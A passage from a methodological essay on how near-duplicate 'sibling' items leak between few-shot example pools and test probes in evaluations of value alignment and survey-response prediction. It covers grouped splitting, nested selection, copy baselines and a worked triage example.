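The pool and the probes came from the same topic, so their questions could be similar, as the gun questions show. One probe is about how important it is for gun owners with children at home to keep their guns unloaded. Another is about how important it is for owners without children to take safety courses. If a battery has five questions and a random fifth of the answers go into the pool, the chance that the pool contains an answer to at least one of the other four questions in a probe's battery is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59 per cent. In the one full prompt that Hwang and colleagues print, however, the retrieved opinions are about sport shooting and illegal gun sales, and neither reveals the answer about safety courses.

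A newer model gains about as much. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, gave GPT-5 a written profile of each respondent, with or without the person's five most relevant past answers. They also tested their own method, which trains a small set of extra weights for each person on top of Llama 2, a much older model. These are the percentages of exact answers:

| Survey | GPT-5, profile only | GPT-5, profile and five answers | Aplaud+ |
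|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 53.9 | 63.8 | 68.3 |
| Trust in science | 61.7 | 70.0 | 79.7 |
| Family and relationships | 49.5 | 61.7 | 63.8 |
| Economic inequality | 45.7 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| General Social Survey | 46.9 | 51.1 | 39.7 |

Li and colleagues used the 200 most active respondents in each survey. They reserved some questions for the profile only, which prevents one obvious leak. They split the rest into 80 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. They do not describe keeping questions from the same battery together, and each of the first four surveys covers a single broad subject, so the past answers probably covered questions closely related to the test questions.

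As a further check, they trained the weights that all users share on people who appeared nowhere else in the experiment. Accuracy stayed within a point on four surveys and fell by about three points on the one about trust in science. This makes it unlikely that the shared weights had memorized the test respondents. The check does not address siblings, because the second stage still trains on each test person's answers to other questions in the same survey.

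Splitting by date does not necessarily remove siblings either. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, 2026) used a Dutch panel to predict people's later answers from those they gave before 2023. Retrieving past answers produced the clearest gains, but prediction for individuals remained limited. Long-running panels often repeat their questions, so a model can predict an answer by retrieving the person's answer to the same question from the year before, without inferring anything about their values.

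In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which used a German household survey, models predicted better from a respondent's raw past answers than from a summary of them. This is consistent with lookup, since a summary usually loses exact answers, but it also loses detail that a model could use to infer an attitude. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that progress depends on working out which past answers matter for a given question. A program that does this well will also be good at finding siblings wherever the split allows them.

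### A country's answers as examples

In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2024) used World Values Survey answers to steer models towards a country's values. They turned 237 questions into sentences with a blank, such as "Religion is _ to me". Each prompt contained five example sentences, filled in with the country's majority answers.

On each of 117 questions, Llama 3 8B gave at least one answer that differed from the US majority's when it had no examples. Choenni and Shutova then added the five examples that shared the most words and letter sequences with each probe. The share of matching answers rose on 73 per cent of the 117 questions and fell on 18 per cent. Random examples helped less. These figures exclude the other 120 questions, on which every answer already matched the majority's and examples could only have lowered the share.

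Choosing examples by shared wording put sibling questions in the prompt, as expected. In one case, the probe is about confidence in the government, and the examples give the majority's confidence in parliament, the press, the banks, the courts and the police. In another, the probe is about whether immigration increases the risk of terrorism, and in one example the majority disagrees that immigration increases crime.

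Choenni and Shutova print three successful cases in full. In all three, the example closest in meaning to the test question has the right answer, so Llama could have copied it. A majority vote among the five examples would have been right in only one case, so Llama can't have simply counted votes in the other two. Llama's explanations suggest that it inferred a general attitude, such as a "generally positive view of immigration", but it wrote them after answering, and they may not describe how it chose. In a few other cases, it explained that it had agreed because the earlier statements were also agreed with.

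The third case also shows a weakness in holding out whole topics. The probe is a question about whether women are less corrupt than men, which is in the survey's corruption section. The most useful examples are questions about whether men make better political leaders and business executives, which are in the social values section. Splitting by the survey's topics would leave these closely related questions in the pool.

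### World Values Survey data in training

A model's training data can also overlap with the World Values Survey. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares several datasets for fine-tuning models on particular cultures. CultureLLM starts from 50 World Values Survey questions with each culture's real answers and adds rewordings. CulturePark is built from chatbot discussions of the survey's topics, and CultureSPA consists of invented questions in the survey's style. Researchers commonly test such models on the survey itself or on GlobalOpinionQA, which combines it with the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys.

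Yao and colleagues kept only the Pew questions from GlobalOpinionQA to reduce the overlap. They also added two tests in other formats: CulturalBench, which asks about cultural knowledge, and open-ended questions from PRISM. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the first row, the model has no extra training and is instructed to speak for the culture.

| Training data | Link to the World Values Survey | World Values Survey | GlobalOpinionQA, Pew part | CulturalBench, hard version | PRISM, out of 5 |
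|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 65.0 | 55.8 | 36.7 | 3.36 |
| CultureLLM | Questions and answers | 65.5 | 57.1 | 34.8 | 3.12 |
| CulturePark | Topics and source data | 57.8 | 56.5 | 34.4 | 3.11 |
| CultureSPA | Style of question | 62.0 | 52.8 | 36.3 | 3.11 |
| CultureData | None | 64.7 | 57.4 | 40.1 | 3.35 |
| CAReDiO | Topics and respondent profiles | 65.3 | 56.2 | 40.2 | 3.87 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that leakage may have inflated the scores of the three datasets based on the survey, which they say do well only on survey-style tests. Their results offer limited support for this. All three datasets did worse than the untrained model on CulturalBench and PRISM, but they did not do especially well on the World Values Survey either. In nine comparisons across three base models, they beat the instruction alone on that survey only twice, by about half a point each time.

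CultureLLM is the most revealing case because it contains real survey answers. With all three base models, it scored 1.3 to 3.3 points higher on the Pew questions than the instruction alone. On the World Values Survey itself, its results ranged from 0.5 points better to 1.4 points worse. If the models were recalling particular answers, the gains should have appeared on the World Values Survey rather than on the Pew questions. General practice with survey questions seems a more likely explanation.

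The overlap was also only partial, since CultureLLM's 50 seed questions could cover at most a fifth of the 260 in the test. Scoring those questions separately would show whether the model had memorized them. Keeping siblings out of the prompt would not remove this leakage, because it comes through the weights.

### Privacy choices from past decisions

*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a privacy dataset, comes closer to separating the different ways past answers help. It records whether 169 people would accept the sharing of sensitive information in 60 invented situations, such as a coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem. Most people judged ten situations. Each situation had nine versions, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability, from anonymous to fully named.

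The model predicts all nine decisions for a new situation from the person's decisions in up to six others. This is a grouped split by situation, but every situation uses the same three-by-three pattern, and the pattern itself carries over. Guo and colleagues varied how much the model could see of the past situations. With six of them, accuracy in per cent was:

| What the prompt shows about past decisions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-8B |
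|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.9 |
| Yes or no only, in shuffled order | 65.9 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
| Yes or no, with the levels of detail and identifiability | 68.7 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| The full text of each situation and version | 72.5 | 72.0 | 60.4 |

The bare decisions show only how permissive a person is overall, which resembles $a_p$ in the formula above. Adding the levels shows which forms of disclosure the person accepts. Together these account for about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's gain and three-quarters of Claude's, although the prompt at that stage does not mention what any past situation was about. Only the last three or four points require the model to relate the content of different situations. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse when it had the full text.

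A model can be right to use the levels, because someone who always objects to sharing names has a real preference about privacy that the model should apply to new situations. Guo and colleagues also found less defensible cases, in which a model predicted "yes" for every version because the person had mostly said yes before. They compared the models with random guessing and constant answers. A copy baseline, such as a vote among the person's past decisions at the same levels of detail and identifiability, would have been a more demanding comparison.

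### Copying an answer or inferring an attitude

Predicting one answer from a correlated one can be legitimate inference about a person. Survey designers ask several related questions partly because several imperfect questions measure an attitude better than one does. If Amara's confidence in the World Bank reflects a general trust in international bodies, a model that uses it to predict her confidence in the WHO has learned something about her that could also help predict her confidence in the United Nations.

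Repeating "a great deal" gives the same prediction without any such knowledge. Questions worded in opposite directions can distinguish copying from knowledge, much as the swapped Okafor and Lind stories do, and surveys already contain some. The World Values Survey asks whether immigration increases crime and also whether it helps poor people establish new lives. Someone who disagrees with the first statement will probably agree with the second, so copying "disagree" would give the wrong answer.

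Survey respondents sometimes give the same answer to every question in a battery without much thought. A model that copies their earlier answers will predict the rest well, while a model that infers a coherent attitude may do worse. High accuracy on these respondents is good evidence that a model can imitate how they fill in a form, but not that it has inferred their values.

How much the test questions differ from the examples also matters if the claim is that a model can infer someone's values, and not just fill gaps in a survey. The question-specific part of an answer, $b_{pi}$, probably combines an attitude toward the whole topic with a reaction to the particular wording, and Ahn and colleagues do not separate the two. If the attitude toward the topic makes up a large share of $b_{pi}$, Amara's view of the World Bank is good evidence of her view of the WHO, but it may still be almost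 no evidence of her views on immigration.

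## How to design a holdout that tests generalization

To claim that a model applies a medic's values to new stories, a tester needs probes whose stories are not in the example pool. A claim about decisions outside triage needs probes from outside triage. The table lists six ways a probe can be new, assuming the pool contains the Okafor and Lind car crash and the target is high moral desert.

| What is new | Example of a probe | What a good score supports |
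|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same crash and people, described in other words | The model recognizes a known case when someone rewords it |
| Characters | The same crash with other names and injuries | The choice does not depend on particular names |
| Scenario | A rescuer and an arsonist after a factory fire, in the same two-patient format | The model applies the preference to new stories of a familiar type |
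| Template | Two medical files, one for a volunteer and one for a looter, and a single helicopter seat | The choice does not depend on how the question is laid out |
| Value conflict | The drunk driver will die without treatment and the rescuer will not | The model can judge how strong the preference is when another value opposes it |
| Domain or answer format | A hospital ranks ten people for a kidney transplant | The preference carries over to decisions unlike triage |

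A probe that is new in one respect can still be familiar in another, so the tester also has to vary surface features such as the order of the patients.

Probes with a new value conflict also need a pool that contains enough evidence to answer them. If no example sets desert against the chance of survival, nothing in the prompt directly shows which one the medic would put first. The pool could still contain indirect evidence, such as cases where the medic puts desert above age and age above the chance of survival.

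One benchmark can cover several levels. *ReasonSTL* (2026), on translating written requirements into logical formulas, describes an ordinary split made after removing duplicates, a second split that holds out whole scenarios, and about 200 requirements that people wrote without the templates. In *MoralReason*, a value alignment study, An and Du (2025) trained models to follow moral frameworks such as utilitarianism and reported large gains on scenarios outside the training data. This result supports a claim about new scenarios, but a claim about new domains or answer formats would need a further test.

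The level at which the data is split can also affect which method looks better. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) compared programs that assign category codes to government purchases. Gupta split the records in four ways: at random, by identical item text, by date and by supplier. On one of the two datasets, the random split showed no clear difference between a program that looks up the most similar past purchase and a fine-tuned language model. On the other three splits, the language model scored 2.3 to 3.6 points higher.

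### Building the groups

Grouping is easiest when a dataset's writers record where each item came from. Every item should carry identifiers for its template, scenario and characters, and for any older story it adapts. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of business data questions, groups items by template family and keeps all of a family's paraphrases and variants in one split.

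The identifier for the older story is easy to forget. Qiu had mathematics templates at three difficulty levels, all derived from the same 100 questions, and first split them separately within each level. As a result, at least 28 of the roughly 35 questions in the pilot sample also appeared in the test sample at another level. Splitting by original question left the main result unchanged but made one of the error-bar corrections look less reliable. Likewise, a factory-fire story adapted from the Okafor and Lind crash story should stay in that story's group.

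For an older dataset without identifiers, the tester has to work out the groups from the text:

1. Replace names, numbers and places with neutral markers, so that variants differing only in these details look alike. The original text stays in the test.
2. Compare every pair of masked items in two ways. Character n-grams, which are short runs of letters, reveal shared wording. Embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, reveal paraphrases that share few words.
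3. Link items $i$ and $j$ if either similarity reaches its threshold, that is, if $s_{\text{wording}}(i,j) \ge \tau_w$ or $s_{\text{meaning}}(i,j) \ge \tau_m$.
4. Treat all items that are connected by links, directly or through other items, as one group.
5. Read a sample of pairs just above and just below each threshold, and adjust the thresholds if the links look wrong.

*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides software that links items and divides them in this way. It was built for proteins and other molecules, but users can supply their own measure of similarity. It finds most links without comparing every pair, which matters for very large datasets. A triage dataset of 500 items has only about 125,000 pairs, so an ordinary computer can compare them all.

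There is no standard similarity threshold for grouping items. *SaltyMeta* (2026) reports grouping short protein fragments that were at least 80 per cent similar, while Lavertu and colleagues used 50 per cent for comparable material. Lavertu and Linnenbrink, with their respective colleagues, both recommend matching the distance between training and test items to the distance the model will face in use. A tester with no sample of future cases can instead read pairs of items and look for the level of similarity at which the stored answer to one is no longer right for the other.

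### Groups that are too large or too small

Links can form chains, so if A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D, all four fall into one group even if A and D have little in common. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) had this problem with photographs of computer hardware. Its first method merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds into a single group. Requiring every photograph to be close to one central photograph in its group cut the largest group to 943 photographs, but two similar photographs can then have different centres and end up on opposite sides of the split.

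In a triage dataset, the equivalent of the white background is a stock sentence such as "You can treat only one of them now". Removing such sentences before comparing items may be enough to break the chain. If it isn't, Lavertu and colleagues' software can divide a large group into clusters with many links inside them and few between them, then delete any training item still linked to a test item. A few-shot tester can keep those items and have the retriever skip them for the probes they are linked to.

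Lavertu and colleagues' results show how much a leaky grouping can matter. They predicted how strongly protein fragments act against bacteria and measured the correlation between predictions and laboratory results. A small neural network reached 0.66 with a random split, 0.58 when a standard clustering tool made the groups, and 0.51 with their own method. The standard tool had left many pairs above the similarity threshold on opposite sides of the split. The network's lead over a simpler linear model also disappeared. They kept the training sets equal in size, so a shortage of data does not explain the drop, although losing whole families of related fragments might explain part of it.

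Adjusting the similarity threshold cannot fix a holdout built on a poor measure of similarity. *On the limitations of molecular representations* (2026) describes clustering about 20,000 molecules by a widely used chemical fingerprint, and warns that a split based on the clusters would put many near-identical molecules on both sides. The same fingerprint would not reveal them, so checking the split requires a different method.

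Two checks for leakage can give very different results. In *IRC-Bench* (2026), models must identify a person, place or event from a description that is not supposed to name it. A search for known names found leaks in 25 of 25,161 descriptions (0.1 per cent), while GPT-4o flagged possible leaks in 34 of 500 (6.8 per cent). GPT-4o used a broader definition of a leak, so the search did not necessarily miss all of the others. Even so, a tester who has only searched for matching text should have a person or a language model read some of the closest pairs across the split.

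Groups can also be too broad. An embedding may group every story in which a rescuer competes with a wrongdoer, because the stories are similar in meaning. Holding out that group would remove all the evidence that the medic cares about what people deserve, which is the underfitting problem Little raised.

The tester can measure the similarity of the situations separately from the similarity of the reasons for the answers. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) takes much the same approach with medical questions, comparing the questions and the scoring rubrics separately. Few pairs were highly similar in both, and the overlap between rubrics seemed to come mostly from reused templates. Two triage items should share a group if they have the same people, place and events, but not merely because both depend on what someone deserves. It also helps to count how many examples in the pool are still relevant to the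 target after the split, and to report the score at a looser and a stricter threshold.

Some testers remove test items instead of forming groups. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, leaves out test sites that were too similar to any training site, because sites from the same criminal toolkit could not be identified. This method is simple, but the remaining test overrepresents unusual cases. A few-shot tester can usually keep the probe and exclude similar examples from the prompt instead.

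### Assigning groups to folds and choosing settings

After grouping, each group goes entirely into one fold. With few groups, random assignment can leave the folds badly unbalanced. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of printed forms, has 70 templates with 100 items each and uses 11 of the templates for the test. Two subject areas that account for 43 per cent of the training templates have no test templates. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes, avoids this imbalance by splitting question families within each subject, with 18 for development and 42 for the test.

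A triage tester should balance the attributes, the correct answers and the position of the correct option. Software that balances only the answers can split a group across folds. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that scikit-learn's StratifiedKFold put duplicates in different folds and that switching to GroupKFold fixed this. The same library's StratifiedGroupKFold keeps groups whole and balances the answers as far as the groups allow.

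The tester also has to choose a retriever, a number of examples and the wording of the prompt. Choosing the combination that scores best on the test makes the method look better than it is. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used people's past judgments of chatbot replies to predict their later ones. It kept 40 of each person's judgments for the pool and 60 for the test, and tried 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of example. The reported gain of up to 9.9 points over the zero-shot baseline is the best of many results on the same test items, so it probably overstates the gain that combination would achieve on new items.

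Nested selection prevents this. The tester sets one fold aside, compares the settings on only the remaining folds, and then runs the best one once on the fold set aside. The tester repeats this until every fold has been the test fold. The inner comparisons must also keep groups whole, because a random inner split would favour whichever retriever is best at finding items from the same group.

A leaky inner split can also make good settings look bad. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes training a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, using pairs of nearly identical items with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, the classifier scored 24 per cent at one layer, well below chance, because the training item closest to each test item always had the opposite label. It scored 56 per cent at the same layer when the pairs stayed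 together. Swapped versions of the Okafor and Lind story could distort a comparison of retrievers in the same way.

A tester who can't run nested selection can fix every setting in advance, as Gupta did. With either method, whoever writes the prompt should not have read the test items, because no way of splitting the data can undo that exposure.

### Blocking siblings and recording the prompts

For each probe, the retriever should exclude the probe itself, every item in its group and any other item directly linked to it. It should do this before ranking, so that the prompt still contains the full number of examples. To measure how much siblings matter, the tester then repeats the run with the siblings restored and an equal number of other items removed at random to keep the pool the same size.

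The program should record the examples it puts in each prompt, along with their order, answers, groups and similarity to the probe. The share of probes with a sibling in the prompt, called $q$ earlier, should be zero in the blocked run, and any other value means the filter has failed.

Reading some of the recorded prompts is worthwhile even if $q$ is zero. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which retrieves worked solutions to help models with mathematics, includes an audit that compared the answer in the top-ranked example with the correct answer to the test problem and found no matches. A triage probe has only two options, so about half the examples would match by chance, and a person therefore has to judge whether the example gives the answer away.

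It also matters who or what labelled the test data. Lobandi and colleagues removed near-duplicates of their test photographs from the training data, then put them back and measured the change in accuracy. About 37 per cent of the test photographs had a near-duplicate. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points when a model had labelled the test photographs, but by less than 0.1 points when people had. They attribute this to the model repeating the labels of duplicates it has memorized, since a labelling model tends to make the same mistake on both copies.

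The result supports the concern about the calculated answers in Mainali and colleagues' insurance dataset, but it does not show that human labels make leakage harmless in few-shot tests. People can label a photograph of a hard drive without knowing how anyone labelled its duplicate, but a medic's answer to one version of the Okafor and Lind story predicts the same medic's answer to the next.

### The conditions to report together

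The tester should report the conditions in this table together, using the same model, probes and target description for all of them.

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (zero-shot) | Every other condition | The total effect of the examples |
| Random examples, siblings blocked | Zero-shot | Help from any solved cases, including their format |
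| Retrieved examples, siblings blocked | Random examples | Help from relevant cases that are not siblings |
| Retrieved examples, siblings allowed | The same with siblings blocked | Dependence on siblings |
| Blocked examples with shuffled answers | Blocked examples with the right answers | Use of the link between question and answer |
| Blocked examples with another target's answers | Blocked examples with the right answers | Whether it matters whose values the examples show |
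| Copy baseline, with siblings allowed and blocked | The model with the same pool | How far lookup alone could go |

An evaluation that selects examples at random needs several draws to measure the variation between sets. He and colleagues drew one set per person and condition, and they acknowledge that they did not measure this variation.

The wrong-target condition is easy to get wrong when each person's examples cover different subjects. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts a news article's category with help from the user's earlier articles. Most of the apparent benefit of having the right person's history seems to have come from having the right topics. Substituting a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but a similar user's history lowered it by only 3.6, and a history assembled from other users'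 articles on matching subjects lowered it by 0.9. For users absent from training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points and may have been zero.

Triage tests can avoid the problem, because two medics can answer the same questions. The tester keeps the example questions and replaces only the first medic's answers with the second's. A good choice for the second medic is one who agrees with the first on about half the examples, such as one who always treats the person nearest death. If the second medic disagreed every time, even a model that merely copied would change its answers a lot, and the tester would learn little from the comparison.

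Another version of this control is to scramble a description of a person. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalized dialogue, the apparent value of personalization depended on whether the evaluator knew the user's profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57 per cent of that effect. The other 43 per cent remained even though the profile no longer matched the user, so comparing the true profile only with no profile would have overstated the effect of the match.

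It also helps to know the highest possible score. Gupta found that identical purchase descriptions often carried different codes, so no program that read only the descriptions could code them all correctly. The limit was 79.4 per cent in one dataset and 98.4 per cent in the other. A medic's or survey respondent's own inconsistency limits alignment accuracy in a similar way.

### Accuracy by similarity to the nearest example

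Similarity is a matter of degree, but a grouped split only separates related items from unrelated ones. To measure the effect of similarity in more detail, the tester can sort the probes by their similarity to the closest example in the prompt and plot the accuracy at each level. Gupta's simplest version has two levels, seen text and new text. On California purchase orders, the best of the older methods was right on 56.0 per cent of items with seen text and 31.9 per cent of items with new text.

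When three companies later used a system that Gupta built, reviewers accepted 32.4 per cent of its suggestions on new text. That is encouragingly close to 31.9 per cent, but the match may be partly luck, since the companies used their own categories and accepting a suggestion is not quite the same as finding it correct.

Lavertu and colleagues made the same comparison within one random split. Their network's predictions correlated with the laboratory results at 0.73 for test fragments at least 80 per cent similar to a training fragment, and at 0.50 for those at most 50 per cent similar. The more similar set had 1,494 fragments and the less similar set had only 231, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on fragments similar to the training data.

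Plotting the gain over the zero-shot baseline at each similarity level, instead of raw accuracy, largely corrects for differences in difficulty. The shape of the curve can also depend on how the developer trained the model. When Malu and colleagues left paraphrases of the test item out of their fine-tuning prompts, the model later did worse on probes that came with very similar examples. A drop at high similarity therefore doesn't prove that a model has avoided lookup.

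### A worked example with 24 templates

Suppose a tester has 500 triage items, each with two patients, and wants to know whether few-shot examples teach a model about moral desert. The item writers used 24 templates but kept no record of them. The more deserving patient comes first in half the items. The tester scores every probe for both a high and a low target and averages the two scores.

Twenty items are word-for-word copies, and removing them leaves 480, or 20 per template. The first attempt at linking puts 310 items in one group because they all end with the same sentence. When the tester leaves that sentence out of the comparison, the program produces 21 groups. The tester reads the borderline pairs and finds one bad link, between the car crash and a story about a flood, which share only the question of what people deserve. Removing that link gives 22 groups. Twenty contain a single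 template, and two contain a pair of templates that tell the same story in different settings.

The tester divides the templates into six folds of four, keeping each pair together and balancing the type of injury and the correct answers. Each test fold has 80 probes and a pool of 400 examples. The tester compares 12 settings, which combine two retrievers, three numbers of examples and two prompts. Nested selection takes 57,600 model calls, since each of the six rounds tries 12 settings on 400 probes for two targets. The tester then runs all the conditions on two models, A and B, for which the inner folds have chosen the same settings. The copy baseline picks the option whose description is closest to the one chosen in the nearest example.

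| Condition | Model A, per cent | Model B, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62 | 62 |
| Random examples, siblings blocked | 70 | 63 |
| Retrieved examples, siblings blocked | 76 | 64 |
| Retrieved examples, siblings allowed | 82 | 86 |
| Blocked, shuffled answers | 61 | 62 |
| Blocked, answers from a medic who treats whoever is nearest death | 58 | 61 |
| Copy baseline, siblings blocked | 52 | 52 |
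| Copy baseline, siblings allowed | 84 | 84 |

For the margins of error, the tester treats each group's average gain as one observation, which is approximate because two groups are twice the usual size. If the gain with siblings blocked varies across groups with a standard deviation of 14 points, the 95 per cent interval extends about 6 points either way. The report on Model A could read:

> Retrieved examples raised alignment accuracy from 62 to 76 per cent on triage templates absent from the pool, a gain of 14 points (95 per cent interval 8 to 20, 22 groups). Allowing examples from the same template into the pool added 6 points (1 to 11).

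Model A has learned something from the examples that it can use on new templates. Shuffling the answers removes the gain, and using another medic's answers lowers accuracy below the zero-shot baseline, so the gain depends on what this medic chose. The copy baseline is close to chance when siblings are blocked, so copying from the nearest remaining example cannot explain the result. The evidence supports a claim about new triage templates, but the tester would need different probes for one about kidney transplants.

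Model B would have beaten Model A in an ordinary comparison, 86 per cent to 82. With siblings blocked, Model B gains only 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. Siblings account for 22 of the 24 points it gains when they are allowed, and its accuracy is then close to the copy baseline's. Underfitting is an unlikely explanation. Model A gained 14 points from the same blocked examples, so they must contain useful evidence about the medic. Model B could still be bad at inferring values without being a copier. Changing the answers on the siblings, as in the experiments with planted examples, would show whether it copies.

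The gains at different levels of similarity show the same contrast:

| Similarity of the closest example | Siblings | Probes | Gain, Model A | Gain, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Blocked | 160 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Blocked | 240 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Blocked | 80 | 18 | 6 |
| Above 0.9 | Allowed | 480 | 20 | 24 |

Model A's gain rises gently as the examples become more similar. Model B's stays small until siblings appear and then jumps by 18 points.

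Model B's interval is so wide that the model may have learned nothing or gained as much as 8 points. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 84 groups. Larger tests often have this problem too. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which has 100 mathematics templates in each of 15 languages, reports a standard error of 2.29 points for one model in one language and estimates that halving it would take 400 templates.

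Earlier results can at least make the interval around a score more realistic. Qiu used separate pilot data to estimate how similar scores were within a template, then widened the ordinary intervals accordingly. For scores based on one attempt per problem, the widened intervals contained the true score 93 to 98 per cent of the time, even with only ten templates. The pilot needed about 15 separate source questions to be reasonably reliable, and Qiu warns that an estimate from one model may not apply to another.

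### Keeping part of the test private

If the tester publishes the 24 templates, developers may train on them, and private variants of the same templates would then offer only partial protection. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* comes with software that can generate millions of new variants, but according to its documentation, a model could still memorize the templates.

The private part should therefore consist of whole templates, preferably written by different people who did not start from the public ones. Before using these templates, the tester should run the linking procedure on the public and private items together. Any private template that falls into the same group as a public one belongs in the public set.
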